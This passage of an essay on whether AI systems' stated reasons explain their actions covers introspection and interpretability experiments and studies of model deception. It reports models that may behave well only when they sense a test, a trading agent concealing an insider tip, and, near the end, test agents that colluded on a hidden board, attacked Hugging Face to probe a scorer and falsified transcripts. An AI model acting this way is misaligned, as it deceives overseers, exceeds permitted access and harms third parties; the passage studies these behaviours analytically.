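We can't distinguish these by counting how often the assistant mentions the email. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests a better method. It has the model continue many times from different points in a chain of thought, to see how the sentences that a hint encouraged affect the final answers. The hint might make the model reason in a way that would look obviously flawed without it, or it might bias each sentence a little until the effects add up. It might change only how the model frames the question at the start, or only how it weighs the evidence at the end.

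Ana's company may still want to know about the email even if the sentence about the meeting did affect the action. *Lie to Me* reports that other researchers distinguish faithfulness from *monitorability*, because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors.

### Can a model detect its own states?

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) compares three ways of finding out why a language model does what it does: running experiments on its behaviour, examining its internal workings, and asking it, as we usually do with people. Asking is most useful if the model has information about itself that an observer couldn't work out from its behaviour. Morris and colleagues tested this in people by comparing them with observers. Researchers can test it in models by inserting something into a model and checking whether it can detect the insertion.

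A model's internal activity consists of many numbers. Researchers can find a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and add it while the model is doing something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers told models that they might inject "thoughts" in this way, then asked whether the models noticed any. In control trials they injected nothing. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the researchers injected it at the right layer and strength.

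That rate is low, even though the conditions were the most favourable, but it would be hard to explain by lucky guessing, because the models also had to name the concept. They also could not have inferred the concept from their own text. A model that has started writing in capitals could infer that something has made it think of capitals, but these models reported an injected thought before the injection had affected their output in a revealing way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar requirement in its scoring. A response counts as a success only if the model's statement that it noticed the thought comes before it names the concept, or at the same time.

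Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model can deny that a concept was injected even when it has, in some sense, detected the injection. They injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked it about them later. It normally answered that nothing had happened, but its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers.

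When the researchers then gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. False alarms rose by only 0.6%, which suggests that the document didn't just make the model more willing to say yes. The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61, where perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give about 3.2.

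A model that detects an injected concept has noticed something about its own state, which is far from knowing why it acted. Some other experiments test something closer to that. Models trained to take risks can sometimes report that they are risk-seeking, which is a fact about how they choose. *Self-Interpretability* argues that models can also describe more complex processes behind their decisions. But a model that can report one of its states may not be able to report others, and Claude's account of how it added numbers was wrong.

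### Learning about a model by talking to it

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that people should learn about models by talking with them. In *agentic interpretability*, the model works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help her understand it. They compare the model to a good teacher. For example, if Ana said she didn't see why her assistant chose a slow train, it could notice that she had forgotten the company's rule on flights and explain how the rule affects its bookings.

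Kim and colleagues accept that this method may miss important behaviour, and that it may be the wrong tool if a model is successfully deceiving people. They think examining the model's internals may be more suitable for high-stakes safety work. They also imagine combining the two methods, with researchers changing a model's internal states while asking it to explain the effects, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see.

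But conversation can mislead even when the model isn't deceptive. A model good at working out what Ana finds puzzling will also be good at finding an explanation that satisfies her, and the account of carrying the 1 would satisfy almost anyone. Kim and colleagues say that evaluation is difficult because the user's responses are part of the method. They suggest checking whether the conversation helps with a further task, such as finding a fault in the model more quickly. For Ana, the obvious test is whether she can now predict what her assistant will book when the circumstances change.

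### Testimony and working

When a person tells us her reason, we usually learn what she thinks counts in favour of what she did. We may also learn what she will do next, partly because giving a reason can change her. Vogel and colleagues report that people who accept an option swapped for the one they chose sometimes come to prefer it, and that this change can last at least a week. So a reason that was false when someone gave it may become a true explanation of what she does later.

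A model has learned from many human explanations, so when it gives a reason, we learn at least what sort of explanation people would find appropriate. We still need to check whether it acted for that reason, but this is often easier with a model than with a person. We can't put the woman back in the shop with no memory of the stockings and see what she chooses when they are in a different order, but Ana's company can delete the note about her sickness and rerun the same request as many times as it likes.

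The comparison with people is least helpful when the model's reasoning is part of what produces its action. Suppose a woman multiplies two large numbers on paper. The figures she writes down are part of how she does the calculation, not testimony about it, and if somebody secretly changed one, she would probably get a different answer. A chain of thought can work in the same way. If the assistant writes that the nine o'clock train arrives before the meeting, and books it because it has written this, we need to ask whether it would have booked a different train if the sentence had been different, not whether the sentence is a sincere report.

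Even then, the written working needn't contain everything that mattered. The woman may do some of the multiplication in her head, and a model does a lot of calculation before it writes each token. The instance that answers Ana's question a week later may have only the stored text to go on. If the text contains the right explanation, the instance can give it to her, but so could a colleague who had read the same file.

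## Can a model's inner workings show why it acted?

If Ana's company doesn't want to rely on what its assistant writes, it can ask researchers to look inside the model. *Interpretability research* studies a trained model's internal computations to explain its outputs. Anthropic's researchers used it to find that Claude had not added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. They learned *how* the model got 95, but Ana wants to know *why* her assistant booked a train, and it isn't obvious that she can learn that from the same methods.

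### Finding a concept and changing it

A model's *activations* are the numbers its layers compute as it runs, and a *feature* is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to something people can understand.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a well-known example. In 2024, researchers trained a second network to rewrite the activations of one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet as a list of 34 million numbers, only about 100 of which were active at a time. One of these numbers became active when the model received text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that number, Claude started talking obsessively about the bridge.

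Chalmers connects these two findings with two principles that philosophers have used to say what a mental state represents:

- *Information*: a state represents something if it correlates with that thing in the right conditions.
- *Use*: a state represents something if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing.

Correlation alone is weak evidence, because activations may contain information that the model never uses. In another study, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and learned to tell from its activations whether a particular square held a black tile. When they altered the activations to indicate a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile better than a black one.

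Researchers could try this on Ana's assistant. Suppose a feature becomes active when the model processes the note about her sickness. If they suppress the feature and run the request again, and the assistant books a flight, then the feature made a difference to the booking by the interventionist's standard.

This resembles neuroscience, except that the researchers have much better access. They can record every activation, change a few and rerun the same request. But they still get the same kind of explanation. The nervous speaker's desire to sound calm affected her voice, but she didn't make it shake in order to sound calm. Likewise, suppressing a feature may change what the assistant books without showing that the assistant was trying to do anything.

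### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Suppose features for "Ana", "flying" and "sick" are all active when the assistant books the train. The model may be representing that flying makes Ana sick, or that it doesn't. Even if we knew it was representing Ana being sick on a plane, it could be expecting this or trying to bring it about.

Beliefs and desires are *propositional attitudes*, since each is an attitude to a proposition, such as that Ana will be sick. Chalmers argues that interpretability researchers should try to identify these attitudes and not just concepts. He proposes a long-term project of *thought logging*, which would record an AI system's most important attitudes over time. His example of a log for a system playing chess goes roughly like this:

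- Goal: I win this game.
- Judgment (80% confident): if I move my queen to f8, I will win.
- Goal: I move my queen to f8.
- Action: I move my queen to f8.

The log contains something very like Davidson's primary reason, with an aim and a belief that connects the aim with the action. But it doesn't answer Davidson's challenge, since the system might have had this goal and this judgment but moved its queen because of something else. Chalmers suggests adding *reason logging*, with links that show when one attitude played a substantial role in forming another. To answer the challenge, those links would have to show that the system moved its queen because of this goal and this judgment.

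A log of this kind could describe the whole system, not only its parts. Chalmers takes the idea from David Lewis, who asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and wants from all the physical facts about him. Lewis's entries begin "Karl believes" or "Karl desires", so they attribute these states to Karl rather than to his neurons, even though the evidence may come from inside him. A log for Ana's assistant could likewise treat facts about features as evidence of what the assistant was aiming at. The researchers might also need facts from outside the model, if externalists like Cappelen and Dever are right about what makes a state about something.

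Hornsby would ask how anyone gets from the features to the entries. Davidson thought that we can't assign beliefs one at a time, because we have to make sense of them together. Chalmers similarly thinks it is plausibly part of what beliefs and desires *are* that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. If so, writing the log requires considering what it would make sense for the system to do, not just translating each feature separately. Chalmers even says that an algorithmic explanation might predict a system's actions without showing why it performed them, although he is a pluralist about explanation and thinks that the algorithmic explanation will often predict better.

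He disagrees with Hornsby about what the attitudes are. To avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds, he allows the log to contain *generalized* attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. This is sensible if we want to make progress with interpretability, but we could then have a complete log of the assistant's generalized attitudes and still not know whether it acted for reasons in the sense that the woman did when she boarded her bus.

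When Chalmers wrote, no method came close to thought logging. Methods like the one used on the Othello network could find only propositions researchers had already decided to look for. The method that found the bridge could find concepts nobody was looking for, but it didn't show how they combined into propositions. It wasn't clear that either method could find goals.

### The words a model is ready to say

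In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) have since described another way to list a model's active concepts without choosing them in advance. They look for words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it is about to say them.

Let *h* be the activations at some layer. A small change in *h* leads to changes in the final layer, which determines the scores of possible next tokens. The researchers calculated the size of these changes, for the current token and later ones, and averaged them over a thousand prompts:

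*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

Multiplying *h* by *J* estimates what *h* would contribute to the final layer in an average context. The model's last step then turns the estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Mathematicians call a table of derivatives like *J* a Jacobian, so the researchers call their method the *Jacobian lens*. Because of the averaging, the lens picks out words that these activations would tend to produce in many contexts, not just the present one.

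In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" pattern for the "Rugby" pattern, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representation of each concept into a part made of lens patterns and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

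The lens can also pick up things that the model is not writing about. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in several layers.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations with a *global workspace*. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences, and accept that a model lacks some of the brain's architecture, such as the loops that send information back from the workspace. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from invited experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global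 workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that Gurnee and colleagues' paper was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

One experiment helps explain how a model can use information without being ready to report it. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. Perhaps Claude also used its method of adding 36 and 59 without having it ready to report.

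The researchers also found that in safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens, even when the model hadn't written that it was being tested. Suppressing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. One possible explanation is that the model had behaved well because it thought it was being tested, just as a child might behave well because she thinks her father is watching.

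That may be true, but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that representing the situation as fake affected what the model did. We don't know whether the model behaved well *in order to* pass. To find out, researchers could vary what kind of test the model believes it is in. If it behaved ruthlessly in a test that seemed to reward ruthlessness, it would be more plausible that it was aiming to pass.

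The lens also detected "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. This is encouraging, but the researchers were studying a model trained to misbehave, so they knew what they hoped to find. We can't tell from the word "trick" who is tricking whom, and an honest model asked to look for malicious code might well represent the same word.

In the paper's last experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted. Words such as "honest" appeared in the lens, and suppressing the new representations removed most of the improvement. So in this case the representations behind the model's potential explanations also guided its conduct, which didn't happen when Claude explained its addition. Gurnee and colleagues still call the lens approximate and incomplete.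 It mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are largely uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers.

### A liar made of coins

Deception is a good test of whether we can discover an agent's reasons, because a false statement is deceitful only if the speaker makes it in order to mislead. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that researchers often attribute deceit to language models too quickly. The paper is a September preprint by one independent researcher, and its experiments cover only two families of models.

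Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses two coins. One determines whether it writes "I will trade on insider information" or "I will not". The other determines whether it adds that it will admit this to the user or that it won't. A quarter of the time, the system says it will trade and won't admit it. Anyone who judged it by its outputs would call it deceitful in those cases, but nothing in the system selects concealment because of what the user would then believe. Biasing the coins toward this statement would make it more common without making the system a liar.

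He identifies four mistakes that researchers can make about language models:

- **Deferred commitment.** They treat a later report of a choice, or of a reason for it, as evidence that the choice or reason existed earlier.
- **Selection misattribution.** They treat an output as what the model preferred, although sampling selected an answer to which the model had given a lower score.
- **Utility misattribution.** They treat a preference for a false answer as deceit without showing that the advantage of misleading somebody contributed to the preference.
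- **Emergence misattribution.** They treat deceptive behaviour in a new situation as evidence that the model came up with the deception itself, although the prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

He tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights are public, so he could read each model's scores before sampling selected an answer.

In a guessing game, he told the models to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run of a game had the same text up to this point, so the model was in the same state every time. When he later asked which option it had chosen, the model spread its answers across all ten. If it had already chosen, it should have given the same answer each time. But when the prompt said that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. When he asked for the value of the chosen option instead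 of its number, both models were right in all 160 cases. So the models could keep track of a secret choice that was stated in the text, but they hadn't made one before the text contained it.

The same thing happened with reasons. Once sampling had selected an option, the model's explanation was an explanation of that option. This is like the people who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen, except that here there was no earlier choice for them to get wrong. (It doesn't conflict with the experiment about soccer. Gurnee and colleagues read "Soccer" from the lens at the last moment before the answer, which doesn't show that the model had settled on it earlier.)

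Shkolnikov tested selection by asking yes-or-no questions about an equipment log, such as whether it contained more than five warnings when it contained seven. The sampling rule left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false, and sampling sometimes produced the false answer even though the model had scored the true one higher.

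### Trading on a tip

His other experiments adapt a 2023 study in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, received an insider tip, traded on it and hid this from its superior. In Shkolnikov's version, a trading system called Alpha has traded on a tip, and its manager Amy asks whether it had inside information. He measured how strongly each model preferred the answer that concealed the tip.

On average, the preference was 33 percentage points stronger for Gemma and 13 points stronger for Qwen when the prompt said that Amy didn't already know. The effects were much larger with positively framed questions (59 and 25 points) than with negatively framed ones (8 points and 1 point). Still, whether the answer could mislead Amy affected which answer the models preferred, while the coins did not. A follow-up experiment did not establish that the effect came from what Amy would end up believing.

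He also gave Alpha the objective of maximising returns. He reasoned that a model pursuing this objective should conceal more when concealment protected the profits and less when concealment lost them. In positively framed questions, the objective increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits and by 3 points when it lost them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. Shkolnikov concludes that the effect did not track the objective, because the objective never reduced the preference for concealment, even when concealment lost money.

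The numbers also fit another explanation. A profit-seeking role might make a model more secretive in general, and the objective might make it more secretive still when secrecy protects profits. This would explain why he found that concealment increased whether or not it protected profits, and increased more when it did. But we can't rely on either explanation, because the models did poorly on his checks of whether they had registered which answer would cost money.

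In the last comparison, all the prompts gave Alpha the objective of keeping its profits and stated that an honest report would forfeit them. Some prompts also supplied a tactic: crediting public analysis and not mentioning the source. This strengthened the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models reasoned first, and Shkolnikov cut their reasoning off before it revealed the answer, the differences were 36 and 29 points. He had not preregistered this experiment. We might expect the same of people, since an employee who stands to gain from a lie is more likely to tell it if her boss suggests it. Shkolnikov accepts that the result doesn't rule out models devising such tactics themselves.

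### Must an aim begin with the agent?

Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment he knows of, including his own, shows that a model has *agency*, which he defines as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. He says this parallels Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely rationalizes an action and the reason for which someone acts. An objective we attribute to a model must causally explain its behaviour, not just make the behaviour look sensible.

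This is a good use of Davidson so far, but Shkolnikov also asks where the objective came from. He thinks that if a prompt, the training data or a harness supplied it, we can explain the behaviour without supposing that the model has an objective of its own.

Davidson's distinction doesn't require an agent's aims to originate with the agent. The woman boarded her bus because she wanted to avoid her creditor, whether she learned to avoid creditors from her mother or worked it out for herself. Most of us got our aims from parents, friends, employers and evolution. Evan hypnotised Marti into wanting to impress him. We may doubt whether she was free, but the wish still explains why she bought hockey tickets.

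Shkolnikov compares a model to somebody who reads out a misleading script. The comparison doesn't distinguish a reader who doesn't know that the script is false from one who knows and reads it to mislead her listeners. Only the second is lying, because lying depends on what the reader knows and is trying to do, not on who wrote the script. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows for this, since under it the objective may come from outside, and he demands more only for agency.

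He could reply that the woman has made her aim her own, whereas a model's objective disappears when we delete a sentence from the prompt. This difference is real, and he suggests testing whether an objective survives when the harness is removed. But it concerns how long an aim lasts. A temporary clerk who files invoices only because her manager asked her to, and forgets about them at five o'clock, still files them for a reason. And if the agent is the whole system, as seemed best for Ana's assistant, an objective stored in the harness is already inside the agent.

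Shkolnikov suggests that a Venus flytrap has agency in his sense, because its environment does not fully specify its internal state. But evolution gave the flytrap its biological objectives, much as training might give a model its objectives. If a model lacks agency because its objectives came from outside, the flytrap seems to lack it too.

The origin of an aim does matter for other purposes, such as deciding whom to blame and whether developers should change a prompt or the training.

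### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

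METR thinks that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, and they were looking for another way to pass. They could already produce the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would also read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had not found its answer as instructed. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

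According to METR, OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they had. As in Othello's case, the explanation has to mention their false belief, here that the check was in place. Given that belief, information about the scorer would have been useful to them, but more answers would not.

According to METR, the agents that joined in were also generally inclined to help their "peers". They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but thought it would help the group's research. Some agents on the board had already risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. One that had promised to do this hesitated, weighed the benefit to the group, and concluded: "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice... We'll honor."

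The evidence for all this consists mainly of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw chains of thought. Few historians have so much evidence about anyone's motives. But METR has several reservations about it:

- The researchers could not read most of the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes. These often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that they had lied.
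- Many transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. The falsifications that METR found were small and easy to spot.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that it removed nothing important to the conclusions without the report saying so.
- It was outside the scope of the investigation to ask how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some cases.

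A chain of thought can also leave out a factor that changed what the model did, as the experiments with hints showed. The best way to check would be to rerun the same agents in the same situation with one thing changed. METR couldn't do this with the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The models' activations also weren't among METR's main sources. So METR supports its account of the motive by showing that it fits what the agents wrote and did, which is how we usually support claims about people's motives.

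Shkolnikov says the same incident is strong evidence of capability and risk but not of malicious or deceptive agency, since the task prompt supplied the objective and the harness kept the agents working towards it. METR's evidence suggests this is too simple. The prompt told each agent to complete its own task using only the permitted method, which doesn't explain why an agent would risk failing that task to help others. Training may explain it, or the agents may have taken requests on the board to be instructions. Even if one of these explains where the aim came from, the agents might still have acted on it.

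### What to repair, what to expect and what made sense

METR had already set out what it thinks such an investigation should cover. The Decoder reports that METR's questions include how an agent's reasoning evolved, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. These questions call for different kinds of explanation.

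| Question | What helps to answer it | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| What should the developer repair? | The training, prompts and internal features that made a difference | Did training reward agents for helping each other? Would fewer of them have joined if a certain feature had been inactive? |
| What will the system do elsewhere? | Its aims and beliefs, tested in new situations | Will agents help their peers when there is no scorer to fool? |
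| Did its conduct make sense, given its aims? | The considerations it acted on | Why look for clues about the scorer when it already had the answers? |

An internal explanation could be enough to fix the agents' behavior. If suppressing a feature reliably stopped them from joining attacks, OpenAI might suppress it without knowing whether it amounted to a wish to help. But OpenAI would need to know what else the feature does, because a feature that leads agents to help one another may also lead them to help users.

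Knowing the agents' reasons helps us predict what they will do elsewhere. If they joined because they wanted to help their peers, we should expect them to help even when nobody asks. If they joined because they took the messages to be instructions, we would expect them to stay out when they only overhear what the others are planning. Both explanations fit much of what the agents did in July, but an experiment could distinguish them. Interpretability might also help, if researchers could find out whether an agent represented a message as an order or as a request from a friend.

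Whether the conduct made sense is a question about the agents' reasons. A complete record of their activations would answer it only if someone could work out from the record what the agents believed about the scorer. Their reasons also matter in practice. If OpenAI had concluded that the agents wanted the answers, it might have hidden the answers better, but the agents already had them and would still have gone looking for the scorer.
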